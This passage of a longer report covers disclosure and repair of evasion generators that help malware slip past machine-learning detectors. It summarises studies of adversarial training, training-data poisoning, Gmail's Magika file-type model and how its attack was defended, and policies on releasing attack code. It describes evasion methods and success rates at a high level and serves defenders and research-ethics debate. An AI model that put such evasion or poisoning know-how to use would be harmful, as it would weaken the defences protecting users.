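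Spring and colleagues were more hopeful about the long run. They expected weaknesses in trained models to add at most a few hundred vulnerability ID numbers a year, and suggested a specialist response team for open-source machine learning, like those that already serve industrial control systems. Medical device makers also once had little contact with security researchers, until regulation and an industry group for sharing information gradually brought them together.

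### What multi-party disclosure can handle

Security researchers have dealt with shared flaws before. CERT/CC published the Cylance note in August 2019. That month it also published notes on HTTP/2, a standard for carrying web traffic, and on Bluetooth, each covering products from many manufacturers. In multi-party disclosure, a researcher or coordinator privately tells several affected companies, and they agree on a common publication date.

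Spectre and Meltdown are the best-known examples of flaws shared by many products. These flaws in processor design affected most of the world's computers, but Intel, AMD and Arm had designed most of the processors concerned, and a few companies controlled the main operating systems, so the researchers knew whom to notify first. The companies worked on their responses for about half a year, but the news came out in January 2018, several days before the agreed date.

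Some of this applies to malware detectors. Antivirus vendors are identifiable companies, most with security staff, and Microsoft's MAPP programme shows that one organisation can send confidential warnings to many of them at once. They can also update their products quickly, as BlackBerry Cylance did. If a researcher has shown that a generator evades five named products, a coordinator can write to those vendors and agree on a disclosure date.

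Secrecy is much harder to maintain with hundreds of vendors. If each company had a 1% chance of leaking the report during the embargo (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 3% with three companies, 51% with the 70 or so products on VirusTotal, and 95% with 300. A careful coordinator might do better, but a report that goes to a whole industry cannot stay private for long. Leaving out the smaller vendors would help protect the secret but put their customers at greater risk.

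The vendors would also struggle to tell whether the report concerned them. A manufacturer can look up whether its headphones use the affected version of Bluetooth, but a detector vendor must test its own product, since two products that use the same training method may give different results if their training data, thresholds or other layers differ. Testing requires altered malware or the generator itself, so the coordinator would have to send dangerous material to every company on the list.

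The vendors would also have no common repair to wait for. A standards body can publish a corrected protocol for everyone to adopt, but each detector vendor would have to find its own combination of retraining and other defences. They would finish at different times, so a single publication date would be too early for some and later than necessary for others.

The practical course is to notify the vendors whose products the researcher has evaded, along with the owner of any shared model, and to leave the rest to general advice like VU#425163. This makes the duty to notify depend on what the researcher chose to test. Hu and colleagues, for example, had only MalConv's owner to notify, however many commercial products shared the weakness. Researchers could therefore avoid testing commercial detectors, since each one they evade adds another company to notify and perhaps another delay before they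 can publish.

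## Whether retraining repairs a detector as a patch repairs software

Notifying a vendor is useful only if the vendor can act on the report. The maker of a home router can write a patch, while the maker of a learned detector can retrain it, usually on new examples that include some of the missed malware. Customers receive an update in both cases, but the vendor can promise much less about a retrained model than about a patch.

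### Removing a fault and moving a boundary

The router's patch replaces the faulty check, so the router rejects every empty password, whichever script sends it. The researcher who reported the flaw can confirm this in a minute. Some patches are incomplete, but a correct one removes the fault, which will not return unless somebody changes that code again.

A learned detector uses a boundary, rather than a check, to separate the files it passes from the files it flags. Retraining shifts the boundary so that the detector flags the samples it missed, and it will probably flag very similar files too. The vendor can't be sure how the detector will classify other files, and the detector may wrongly flag some harmless programs.

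*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) gives a formal definition of a detector that would need no such repair. Slightly simplified, a detector is robust if, for every program P and every version P′ that the attacker is able to make from it,

if f(P) ≥ τ, then f(P′) ≥ τ

where f is the detector's score and τ is its threshold. In other words, a detector that catches the original also catches every altered version. The patched router meets an equivalent condition for empty passwords. A vendor that retrains on 10,000 altered files has evidence about 10,000 values of P′, and the attacker can choose from vastly more.

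### Why detectors need retraining anyway

A patched router stays patched, but a detector that nobody touches gets worse. The cause is drift, the gradual change in harmless and malicious software that makes an unchanged detector less accurate. In a collection of Windows malware from 2024, between 27% and 50% of each month's malware families had not appeared the month before, according to Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*

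Researchers often measure the damage with the F1 score, which combines precision with the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) followed seven Android malware detectors over three years. It scored them by F1, which is 100 if a detector catches all malware and raises no false alarms, and is low if either precision or detection is low. The detectors' mean F1 was 80.4 in the first month after training. Without updates, it averaged 26.7 over the whole period.

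Detectors also become easier to evade as they age. REPLICANT is a program that learns to alter malware so that detectors miss it. It succeeded with 70.0% of malware from the same year as the detectors' training data, 78.7% from one year later, 89.4% from two years later and 95.4% from three years later. These tests used only malware that every detector caught before alteration, so the rise does not simply reflect files that the detectors already missed.

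Malware developers cause some drift deliberately. *Trident* (2026) cites evidence that they often submit early versions of their work to public detection tools. It also notes that experts must label new samples before anyone can retrain on them, which takes time and money. Researchers therefore ask experts to label only the most informative files, a method known as active learning. McFadden and colleagues' detectors received 400 newly labelled files a month. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) tests another way to save effort, retraining only when the incoming files have measurably changed.

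A vendor will keep retraining its detector whether or not anyone reports a weakness, so it can easily send out a repair. But each later update again changes which files the detector flags.

### Training against an attacker

Ordinary retraining follows whatever malware turns up. In adversarial training, the defender goes looking for the detector's mistakes. The defender attacks the detector, collects the altered malware that passes, labels it malicious, adds it to the training examples and retrains. Then the defender attacks the new version. McFadden and colleagues write the aim as a min-max problem, which in slightly simpler notation is

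min over φ of E[ max over x′ ∈ Δ(x) of L(f(x′; φ), y) ]

Here x is a training file, y is its correct label, and Δ(x) is the set of altered versions that the attacker could make. The detector's adjustable parameters are φ. L is the loss, a number that grows as the detector's answer gets worse, and E is the average over the training files. The inner part finds the altered version of each file that gives the highest loss, and the outer part adjusts φ to minimize the average of those losses.

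Suppose an attacker can make three working versions of a malicious file. The detector scores them 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and its threshold is 0.5. A common loss for malicious files is −ln(score), which gives 0.11, 0.51 and 1.61. The inner step picks the third version because it has the highest loss. The outer step then adjusts the detector until that version scores, for example, 0.7. The second version may now have the highest loss, so the defender trains on it next. But if the attacker makes a fourth version that the defender left out of Δ(x), nothing in the formula raises its score.

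Nobody can try every version of every file, so defenders rely on an attack program, such as an evasion generator, to find the cases a detector gets wrong. How well the detector is trained then depends on how well that program finds them. Kozák and Jureček (2025), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, describe testing and strengthening detectors as the main use of generators, though they acknowledge that criminals can use them too.

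### What it did for seven Android detectors

McFadden and colleagues trained their seven detectors adversarially for 15 rounds, with REPLICANT as the attacker. They measured the attack success rate, the share of malware that a detector caught before alteration and missed afterwards. Unlike the evasion rate in the MalGPT paper, this rate excludes files the detector already missed.

After the 15 rounds, REPLICANT succeeded 9.9% of the time on average. APG, an older attack not used in the training, succeeded 16.3% of the time. The test was demanding because both attackers had full access to the detectors.

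Training with APG's samples worked much less well. Afterwards, APG still succeeded 35.6% of the time on average, and REPLICANT 62.4%. McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the samples. APG always makes the change that looks best at each step, so it keeps returning to the same few modifications, while REPLICANT produces many different versions of each file as it learns. Results also varied widely between detectors. Even after training with REPLICANT's samples, APG beat one detector 51.2% of the time and another 3.7% of the time.

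The hardened detectors were initially worse at ordinary malware detection, with a mean F1 of 74.8 in the first month, compared with 80.4 without adversarial training. If 1,000 of 10,000 apps are malicious, and precision equals the detection rate, a detector with an F1 of 80.4 catches 804 malicious apps and raises 196 false alarms. At 74.8, it catches 748 and raises 252. The harm caused by false alarms makes vendors cautious about changing a detector.

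The loss varied between detectors. One fell from 78.7 to 60.8, while another improved slightly. Over three years without updates, the hardened detectors had a somewhat higher mean F1 than the others (29.5 against 26.7), perhaps because training on altered samples helped them detect some of the malware that came later. *One Detector Fits All* (2025), a study of malicious packages in software repositories, reports that adversarial training made a detector up to 2.5 times as robust with no loss on ordinary samples, although the robustness test used the same kinds of alteration as the training.

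In another experiment, McFadden and colleagues trained the detectors against only half of the modifications available to the attacker. When REPLICANT was limited to the same half, it succeeded 8.7% of the time. They then gave it the remaining modifications in stages, and with the full set it succeeded 91.3% of the time.

A patch does not fail in this way. Once a router is patched to reject empty passwords, an attacker can't get in by writing a cleverer script to submit one. Leaving out half of the modifications is a severe test, and a vendor with a fuller list would do better, but a vendor can't know which modifications are missing until an attacker uses them.

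### Protection against one attack and not another

Li and colleagues found a similar limit in a Windows malware detector that they retrained every month. They tested two attacks, PGD and MalGuise. PGD, a standard laboratory method, changes the detector's numerical inputs and requires full knowledge of the model, but it doesn't have to produce a working program. MalGuise alters real programs and uses only the detector's score. Before any defence, PGD always succeeded and MalGuise succeeded 13% of the time.

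Adversarial training against PGD reduced PGD's success rate to as little as 3.2%, and training against MalGuise reduced MalGuise's to about 5%. But PGD still evaded the detectors trained against MalGuise every time, and training against PGD did not consistently protect against MalGuise. Li and colleagues conclude that a detector can be called robust only against a particular kind of attack.

The failure against PGD may not matter much to customers, since criminals need malware that runs. The opposite failure is more worrying, because a vendor could harden its detector against PGD, the standard laboratory attack, and report excellent results while gaining little protection against programs altered to evade it.

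More adversarial training was not always better. The faster defence against MalGuise took about 46 minutes a month, including generating the altered samples, and the detector still caught almost as much unaltered malware as before. A more thorough version took more than 18 hours, lowered MalGuise's success rate by only about two further percentage points, and reduced detection of unaltered malware by 32% to 44%.

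### A repair for one class of changes

One kind of detector comes closer to a patch. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, present MalSets, an Android detector whose score cannot fall when an attacker only adds material to an app. If S is the set of features that the detector finds in an app and o is anything the attacker adds, then

f(S ∪ o) ≥ f(S)

The symbol ∪ means the app now contains both sets. This property comes from how the detector calculates its score, so it doesn't depend on which altered samples the defender collected. It satisfies the formal definition of robustness for additions. None of the five attacks in the study evaded MalSets, not even one designed with full knowledge of the model.

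The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who remove or disguise what is already in an app, which Herzog and colleagues leave out of scope. A detector of this type also has to ignore evidence that an app is harmless, because an attacker could add such evidence. An earlier design lost about 13% of its detection rate as a result. In the researchers' tests, MalSets avoids most of that loss and performs as well as the best ordinary detectors. But a vendor can't get the guarantee by retraining an existing product and has to build a new one. On Windows, the method would cover only part of what a detector examines.

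Still, if a generator only adds material, the maker of such a detector could truthfully say it had fixed the problem. Adversarial training doesn't justify so strong a claim about any class of changes, because it provides test results but no proof.

### Keeping the repair through later updates

Because of drift, a vendor must keep updating a detector after hardening it. McFadden and colleagues tested how those updates affect the hardening. The attacker in the results below was a version of REPLICANT that could submit each file up to twenty times and learned only whether the detector had flagged it. Both columns show averages over three years.

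| Treatment of the detectors | Mean F1 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No maintenance | 26.7 | 93.9% |
| Ordinary monthly updates | 49.8 | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training, then no updates | 29.5 | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training, then ordinary updates | 47.9 | 20.6% |
| Adversarial training, then updates that include new evasive samples | 49.0 | 0.8% |

Ordinary updates did almost nothing to stop the attacker. Adversarial training stopped the attacker almost completely, but without updates the detectors soon became poor at catching ordinary malware. When McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors once and then updated them as usual, the detectors lost some of the protection, because the monthly updates contained no evasive samples to keep the decision boundary where adversarial training had put it. Adding fresh evasive samples to each update kept nearly all the protection and lowered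 F1 by less than one point compared with ordinary updates.

However, the attacker learned its methods at the start and used them unchanged for three years. The earlier experiment suggests how much this helped the defenders. A fixed attacker with full access to the hardened detectors succeeded only 0.1% of the time, while one that had been able to learn against them reached 9.9%. The 0.4% and 0.8% are therefore good estimates for criminals who download a published generator and run it as it is, but not for those who keep developing it.

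Programmers also bring back old flaws by accident, so they keep the old exploits and run them against each new version. A detector vendor can do the same with a collection of altered malware, but the result will be a percentage instead of a pass or fail, and somebody has to decide what percentage is acceptable.

### Gmail's file-routing model

A study of Gmail shows a disclosure of this kind from beginning to end. Gmail first runs a fast scan of attachments for known malware. A model called Magika then identifies each file's type so that Gmail can send it to the right specialist scanner, such as the one for PDFs. Magika doesn't detect malware itself, but if it gets the type wrong, Gmail may send the file to a scanner that wasn't built to examine it.

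Google had released Magika as open-source software, and Gmail used the same trained model, so an attacker could practise on an exact copy without querying Gmail. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, who worked at Google and Google DeepMind, did this in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025). They made Magika misidentify 90% of files across seven common formats by changing no more than 13 bytes in each, and the files remained valid.

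The researchers got the Gmail team's permission before trying the attack on the live service. They then sent an altered malicious PDF to a second account of their own, and Gmail delivered it. The demonstration used only one file, which also had to get past several other checks, so the 90% figure applies to Magika and not to Gmail as a whole. The researchers then worked with the product team on a defence, which Google deployed. The team approved publication, and the researchers say that none of their attacks still worked against Gmail by then. They withheld their attack code from the public.

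Every step of coordinated disclosure took place, in the right order. The paper's ethics section gives no dates, so outsiders can't tell how long the repair took. The circumstances were unusually favourable, because one company owned the model and the product and employed the people who found the weakness. Magika's developers had also said they looked forward to seeing such attacks.

The researchers tried several repairs before they found one that Google could use. The simplest was to retrain the model with a new random seed, the number that determines its random starting point. This shifts the model's boundary slightly. With ten bytes changed, an attack prepared on one such model succeeded against another only 35% of the time, compared with 90% when the attacker had the exact model. But an attacker could train several models and look for changes that worked against all of them. With enough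 models, this was almost as effective as attacking the real one.

The researchers also tried adversarial training. It lowered Magika's accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when the training covered ten-byte changes, and to below 90% when it covered fifteen-byte changes. Even a small drop affects millions of people at Gmail's scale. Nearly every attack succeeded once the attacker changed more bytes than the training had covered. They did not pursue this defence further.

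Google deployed a different defense, in which the system scrambles each file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. Attackers without the key find it hard to build a useful copy of the model. Nasr and colleagues simulated a well-resourced attacker who trained 512 substitute models and succeeded 20% of the time with 50 bytes changed.

That figure has limits, most of which the researchers state themselves. Anyone who obtained the deployed model, or could query it a very large number of times, could still attack it directly. Attacks from unrelated models might also work. The number of changed bytes is a poor measure of effort, because malware authors can usually change as many as they like, and even random changes sometimes fooled the model when there were enough of them.

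Google made the public copy of Magika much less useful for practising attacks and kept the real model secret. In Spring and colleagues' terms, this is a mitigation rather than a fix, because the weakness remains. The researchers aimed only to stop Magika from being the easiest part of Gmail's defences to beat, and they point out that a decade of research has not eliminated the underlying problem.

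### Detectors on servers and on customers' machines

A detector like Gmail's is in one respect easier to repair than a router. Google changed the model on its own servers, so its users did not have to do anything. A patch protects only the owners who install it, as the worms of 2001 showed. An imperfect repair that reaches everyone can therefore protect more people than a perfect patch that many owners ignore. For example, if a perfect patch reaches 60% of routers, 40% remain open to the attack, whereas a retrained detector that reaches every customer but misses 20% of the altered files lets through 20% of first attempts. Attackers can, however, try again with another file.

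A published generator also helps a vendor retrain its detector. The vendor can run the generator on known malware to produce as many altered samples as it needs, and can label them all correctly because they are all malicious. Without it, the vendor has to wait for samples from real attacks and may label them wrongly. If the vendor relies on other antivirus products for its labels, an altered file that fools them may enter the training data as harmless.

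Košťál and Jureček measured how much damage mislabelled training samples can do. Their detector initially missed 26.1% of their altered malware. When they added altered samples with the wrong label, making up 0.5% of the training data, it missed 92.8%. Correctly labelled samples made the detector harder to evade in almost every test. The detector still improved when a tenth of the added samples had the wrong label, but got worse when a fifth did.

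The detector's F1 score on ordinary files hardly changed in most of these tests, so a vendor that checked only that score would have missed the problem. The exact percentages may not carry over to a commercial product, because the training data covered only 17 malware families and the detector did badly on other malware. But the experiment gives vendors a strong reason to want a generator's output directly rather than through criminals. The MalGPT paper could not help them in this way because it came without samples.

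Attackers can also deliberately interfere with retraining. Kozák and Jureček altered harmless programs so that detectors would flag them. These files are safe to run, but they cause false alarms and can make a detector that later trains on them less accurate. When altered harmless files made up 10% of the training data, the detector caught 83.9% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%. With the same proportion of altered malware instead, it caught 86.1%. The difference is small and 10% is a large share of the training data, so the result is more a warning than a demonstrated threat to vendors. Patches carry no comparable risk because programmers do not build them from files submitted by strangers.

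If a generator beats only an old detector design, the vendor's next model may catch its malware before anyone has arranged an embargo. Košťál and Jureček's generators, for example, did well against the 2018 EMBER model but had little success against the 2024 one, and most leading antivirus products also resisted them well.

Detectors on customers' machines are harder to repair. An attacker can buy the product, install it on a disconnected computer and practise for as long as they like without the vendor seeing a query. A secret such as Gmail's key would also be on that computer, and a capable attacker might extract it. Machines that are switched off or isolated from the internet receive the new model late, and attackers can keep an old version to compare with the new one. For instance, BlackBerry Cylance repaired its servers before its customers' computers.

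Many vendors now combine a detector on the user's computer with one on their own servers, as Microsoft does in Defender. A vendor can keep its newest or most secret model on its servers, where it can replace the model quickly and limit queries. A computer without a connection still has to rely on the local detector.

### What a vendor can call fixed

The router's vendor can call it "fixed" without further explanation, but the word means little for a detector unless the vendor also says which alterations it tested, how much the attacker knew, how many false alarms the new version raises and how many attacks still succeed. For example, the vendor might state that version 12 misses 3% of malware altered by a particular generator, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and that it will repeat the test with every update. The researcher who reported the weakness could check the 3% figure by running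 the generator again.

An embargo could end on the same basis. The researcher and the vendor would agree beforehand on an acceptable attack success rate, and the researcher would publish once a tested update reached it. The update need not take long. Li and colleagues hardened their research detector in less than an hour of computing, and BlackBerry Cylance made its first repair in days, though checking for false alarms would add time. The parties would still need a final date in case the vendor never reached the agreed rate, for the same reason that Project Zero sets one for software.

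The vendor's claim would also become outdated sooner than a claim about a patch, because it would cover only the generator as the researcher reported it. Publication lets other people add modifications that the vendor never trained against, and in McFadden and colleagues' experiment such modifications undid almost all the protection. The vendor would then have to obtain the new version, retrain the detector and test it again.

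## Limiting who receives an evasion generator

Vendors need a copy of the generator to test each new version of their detectors, and so does anyone who wants to check the vendors' figures, but criminals could use it too. The makers of Cobalt Strike and Shellter vetted their customers, but criminals still obtained copies. Academic researchers usually give their code away for free, but several have also tried to choose who receives it.

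### What researchers have shared, and with whom

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced APG, the older Android attack that McFadden's team later used to test hardened detectors. They tried it on malware that two research detectors, one of them specially hardened, had caught. Every altered app that their software managed to build evaded its detector, and most took less than two minutes to make. They concluded that criminals could realistically offer such alterations as a service. To encourage work on defences, they shared the code and data with other researchers through a private repository and explained on a project website how to request access.

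Nasr and colleagues published the code for Gmail's defence but withheld the code for the attack, so that criminals could not use it in real malware campaigns. Universities may request the attack code. Gmail was already running the defence at the time of publication, so the restriction probably matters most to other organisations that use the public version of Magika.

The most precise conditions come from research on image search. In *Subverting Fair Image Search with Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Ghosh, Jagielski and Wilson (2022) built a search engine that reorders its results to represent different groups of people fairly. They then altered some images so that the reordering favoured light-skinned men. They offered the code only to researchers at research universities and at companies whose products might be vulnerable. Because attack tools have both good and bad uses, the three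 were more cautious than an earlier team, which had published similar code openly. They set no limits on what recipients could do with the code, since one legitimate use is to audit search engines from outside.

Košťál and Jureček chose to release their collection of 77,943 altered Windows files openly, with a record of how several detectors scored them. They state no conditions of access, and their paper has no ethics section. They explain that generators are hard to set up and need a lot of computing power, and that, as far as they knew, nobody had offered altered versions of real malware on this scale. They did not check that the altered files still worked, so some are probably broken.

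A fixed collection like this is less dangerous than a generator in one respect, because a vendor can add signatures for every file in it, whereas a generator can keep altering malware that no vendor has seen.

| | Open to everyone | On request | Who may ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues | Paper | Code and data | Other researchers |
| Nasr and colleagues | Paper, defence code | Attack code | Universities |
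| Ghosh and colleagues | Paper | Attack code | Research universities, makers of affected products |
| Košťál and Jureček | Paper, altered malware, detector scores | Nothing further | Not applicable |

Open release is also normal for sets of prompts that test whether AI models refuse to write malware. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed 13 public sets and found that none had restricted access, vetting of researchers or a documented takedown policy. This is a weak precedent for releasing a working generator, which is much more dangerous than a list of prompts.

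### Who checks a request

None of the three restricted releases mentions an outside body that vets applicants, so the researchers presumably do it themselves. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, looked at the same problem for programs that fake voices, faces and text. They found researchers trying to work out for themselves whether an applicant was malicious, often by "error-prone ad-hoc Googling". They wanted a vetting system that many teams could use.

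A university email address is easy to check but is poor evidence of what its holder intends. A large university has thousands of students and staff, and the address does not show how well any of them would protect the code. An honest recipient may also have obligations to others, as Microsoft found with members of its early-warning programme whose governments require companies to report flaws.

These rules also exclude people with good reasons to ask. Ghosh and colleagues suggest identifying research universities from lists such as the Carnegie Classification, which covers American institutions, so a university elsewhere would need other proof. An independent researcher would not qualify, and neither would a testing laboratory such as AV-TEST, which could make good use of a generator but is neither a university nor a maker of detectors. Nasr and colleagues invite only universities, and they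 state no way for a rival email provider to get their attack code.

Somebody also has to keep answering requests. Two of the ten people who wrote the Gmail paper have since left Google DeepMind, one for OpenAI and the other for Anthropic. Unless Google gives the job to a particular person, the arrangement could lapse without anyone deciding to end it.

### What happens after a copy leaves

Files made with a restricted generator can still be published, as happened with MalwareTotal, a generator for Windows malware. Its makers did not publish the code but gave it to Košťál and Jureček on request. It was probably the most capable generator in their study, since its makers had reported high evasion rates against two commercial products. Košťál and Jureček fixed bugs in it, adapted it to their own server and trained two new versions, one of them aimed at the 2024 EMBER model. Those versions produced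 24,253 files, about 31% of the published collection.

There is no sign that anyone broke a promise. The recipients wanted the code for research and used it for that. But anyone can now download what the code produced, including people the makers might have refused to give the code to. A team that wants to prevent this has to tell recipients in advance what they may publish.

A written licence could forbid recipients from passing on the code and require them to get permission before publishing its output. Honest recipients would comply, and universities could discipline any of their staff or students who didn't. But a licence could not retrieve a leaked copy, and few academics could pay for anything like the campaign that Fortra and Microsoft ran against cracked copies of Cobalt Strike.

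Researchers could keep the generator's code to themselves by running it and sending altered samples to vendors on request. A vendor would test its detector on the samples, retrain it and ask for more. This would commit a university team to years of unpaid support, and the team would still be distributing malware.

### How much withheld code slows an attacker

Withholding code achieves less when the paper explains the method. Pierazzi et al. and Nasr et al. both describe their attacks in detail, and Nasr et al. add that all of theirs build on methods that were already public. A competent programmer could rebuild these attacks, so withholding the code delays skilled attackers and discourages those who lack the skill or patience.

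Delay can still be useful. Ovadya and Whittlestone give the example of Face2Face, a program that changes a person's expression in live video. Its creators did not share the code, and three years later nobody had turned the technique into an easy-to-use product. By then, however, people without technical training could already use a separate deepfake application. Withholding Face2Face may have held back one technique, but it did not stop people from faking video.

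Ovadya and Whittlestone also point out that wider access to a technology is generally impossible to reverse, which they call an "access ratchet". When the danger is unclear, a team therefore has good reason to start with the narrower release, since it can still publish the code later.

An attacker who has the code may still have to get it working. Košťál and Jureček found that most of the generators they tried relied on outdated software, and some froze while running. One generator sometimes returned a file unchanged or gave the same output for several files, which they noticed only while checking the final collection. Attackers may not bother with software like this, since Litvak found that they rarely reused tools that took deep understanding to operate.

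AI coding agents reduce both obstacles, as Fussell expects for attack tools in general. They can write a program from a description and repair one that no longer runs. How much this helps with an evasion generator is less clear, because a rebuilt program may run but evade far fewer detectors than the original.

A simple comparison shows when faster rebuilding would defeat the purpose of a restriction. Suppose that vendors need t days to retrain and test their detectors once they have the code. If the code is public from the start, attackers can use it at once, and customers are exposed for t days. If the code is restricted, vendors first spend q days obtaining it, while attackers spend b days rebuilding it from the paper. Then

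exposure under restriction = q + t − b days, or zero if that is negative

Restricting access to the generator reduces customers' exposure only if attackers take longer to rebuild it than vendors take to get the code. Suppose vendors need 10 days to get the code and another 30 to retrain their detectors. If attackers take 60 days to rebuild the generator, customers are never exposed. If an AI agent cuts that to 5 days, customers are exposed for 35 days, compared with 30 under open release, where vendors and attackers get the code at the same time.

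These figures are invented, and the model leaves out vendors who rebuild the generator themselves and attackers who never manage to, though those attackers are the best argument for restriction. It still suggests that the researchers could help by sending vendors the code before the paper appears. Vendors would then lose no time to the application process, and the restriction would delay only other people.

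### What restriction costs other researchers

Pierazzi and colleagues criticised an earlier attack on Android detectors because it broke most of the apps it altered. They could not re-evaluate the attack because its code was unavailable and the paper describing it left out necessary details.

Later researchers were luckier with APG, since McFadden and colleagues had a working version for their tests. This shows the value of access, but McFadden has written another paper with Lorenzo Cavallaro, one of APG's four creators, so it doesn't show how a stranger's request would fare. The MalwareTotal case is better evidence that a request can succeed, though it was a single request from a university team, and refusals rarely appear in print.

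Researchers may leave a generator out of their work because they cannot get it. Košťál and Jureček left out some generators for this reason, and others because they seemed too weak or too similar to ones already chosen. A vendor that trains on their collection of samples will therefore have none from the inaccessible generators, which may be just as dangerous as those included.

Ovadya and Whittlestone warn that restricting research can concentrate power in a few groups, giving them too much influence over how the technology develops. A well-known laboratory that emails a request for an evasion generator can expect an answer, but a new researcher at an obscure college may get no reply and then have to rebuild the generator before starting on a defence.

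### What conferences require

Conferences now make part of this decision for researchers. USENIX, an association for computing researchers and engineers, runs one of the main academic conferences on computer security. It introduced an open science policy and new ethics guidelines for the 2025 meeting, according to USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2024). Authors had to make their results public or explain why they could not.

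For 2026, USENIX warned that it would reject even accepted papers if the authors did not openly share their artifacts (the code, data and other materials behind the results) "without a satisfactory reason". A separate page for authors, USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy*, gives immediate rejection as the penalty for not sharing artifacts publicly and permanently, and mentions no exceptions. A cautious team that read only that page might have concluded that it had to publish its generator or submit elsewhere. According to IEEE's *USENIX Security 2026*, authors also had to attest that they had read the ethics guidelines and considered the ethics of their research.

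The rules for August 2027 are clearer. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) lists "adversarial risk" among the acceptable reasons for not publishing an artifact, along with licensing restrictions and harm to the people studied. Every paper needs an appendix that describes its artifacts and how to get them, or explains why the authors cannot provide them. USENIX accepts a paper only on condition that the authors publish the artifacts they can.

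Under these rules, a team with a new evasion generator could keep the code in a private repository, as Pierazzi's team did, if the reviewers accepted its reasons. USENIX does not define adversarial risk, so the outcome would depend largely on the reviewers' judgment. The MalGPT paper would have needed at least a statement about its code.

The reviewers would normally see the generator even if the public did not. USENIX asks authors to submit, if at all possible, even the artifacts they do not intend to publish, and allows only the assigned committee members to look at them. To keep the review anonymous, authors must share the files through anonymous links that do not track visitors and that work until the final decision. A team that plans to vet every recipient therefore has to start by sharing its generator with no record of who opens it. The reviewers are probably trustworthy, but the team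 could not detect a leak.

The ethics and openness rules can also conflict. Anyone can check whether a link to public code works, and USENIX has a committee that does so, but deciding whether the code should be public takes judgement. For 2027, USENIX kept the open science appendix compulsory but made the ethics appendix optional, though strongly encouraged. Reviewers still assess every paper's ethics and can reject it on those grounds. But unless a reviewer objects, a team now has to justify keeping a generator private and does not have to justify releasing it.

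Openness rules also apply to people who receive restricted code. If a second team improves a private generator and submits the result to USENIX, it must publish its version or explain why it cannot. USENIX accepts licensing restrictions as a reason, so a written licence from the original makers would be enough, though an informal understanding might not be.

The 2027 meeting will not accept replication papers, which removes one reward for checking another team's generator. If a generator stays private, the conference's reviewers may be the only outsiders who run it, and USENIX makes testing whether it performs as reported optional.

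### Guidance on releasing attack code

In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) give guidance to researchers who study attacks on language models and other text-processing software. They first examined 80 peer-reviewed papers. About half did not discuss ethics, and none reported a coordinated disclosure. They found no usable code for 36% of the papers, but some of these had broken links or empty repositories, so not all of the missing code was withheld out of caution.

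They advise researchers to contact the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication and to say so in the paper. If coordinated disclosure is impossible, researchers should try to warn others who are affected. They recommend releasing demonstration code "when appropriate", because attackers will always find time to rebuild an attack and defenders often will not. Researchers who keep their code private should explain why and consider whether to publish the finding at all.

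For an evasion generator, this would mean writing to every vendor whose product it had evaded, then waiting two or three months. The advice on code is less helpful, because the hard part is deciding when release is appropriate. The last question is a good one, because a team that considers its code too dangerous for the public should consider how much of that danger remains in the description, especially if AI agents can turn the description into code.

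Ovadya and Whittlestone list options for what to publish, when, and to whom, without recommending one form of release. The last column of the table shows how these options apply to an evasion generator.

| Decision | Options on the menu | Possible choice for an evasion generator |
|---|---|---|
| What | Paper, data, source code, trained model or finished program, in more or less detail | A paper with results, and altered samples kept separate from the generator |
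| When | At once, on a set date, after regular reviews, after a particular event, or in stages | Code only after the affected vendors have shipped a tested update |
| To whom | Everyone, approved applicants, people with a recognised safety clearance, or a trusted community | Affected vendors first, then approved researchers |

Waiting for an event suits an embargo that ends when the attack success rate reaches an agreed level, or on a final date if it hasn't by then. The suggested review every two months would let the team consider new information, such as a rival group publishing a similar generator, after which further secrecy would achieve little.

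Ovadya and Whittlestone also warn that two pieces of research can be dangerous together even if each is harmless alone. An evasion generator needs malware as input, and public collections contain plenty of it. A team that assesses only its own code will therefore underestimate the risk.

Applying their menu of options takes work, so they wanted funding for organisations that would assess risks, vet applicants and manage releases in place of individual researchers. CERT/CC would be an obvious candidate to do this for evasion generators, since it already knows many of the vendors. But it objected to distributing exploits in 2000, and that objection might well apply to a generator too.

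## Who gains from publication

The guidance from USENIX and Lent's team does not explain how to judge whether a release would help attackers or defenders more. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that decide this.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI researchers were borrowing rules from software security without checking that their own work met the same conditions. They were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the larger versions for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews, and it called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Its critics drew on the same field. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published it to show that an attacker could do the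 same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that people who find software flaws often delay publication by only about a month, while OpenAI was taking several.

### What publication adds for each side

Publishing helps an attacker only if it supplies something the attacker would otherwise lack. Some attackers could make the discovery themselves or get it from other criminals. The attacker must also notice the research, understand it and be able to fill in whatever it leaves out.

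People of middling ability gain the most from publication because they are skilled enough to apply the research but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone." A state-backed group with its own machine-learning staff could probably build an evasion generator without help, and a petty criminal could do nothing with a description of one. A ransomware gang with a few competent programmers might gain a lot. Who falls in the zone also depends on what the researchers release. People with little skill or computing power can use a trained generator, whereas a new idea mainly helps those who were already close to having it.

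Like attackers, defenders gain from publication only if it tells them something new that they can use. Their gain also depends on how many more people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how easily it reaches everyone at risk.

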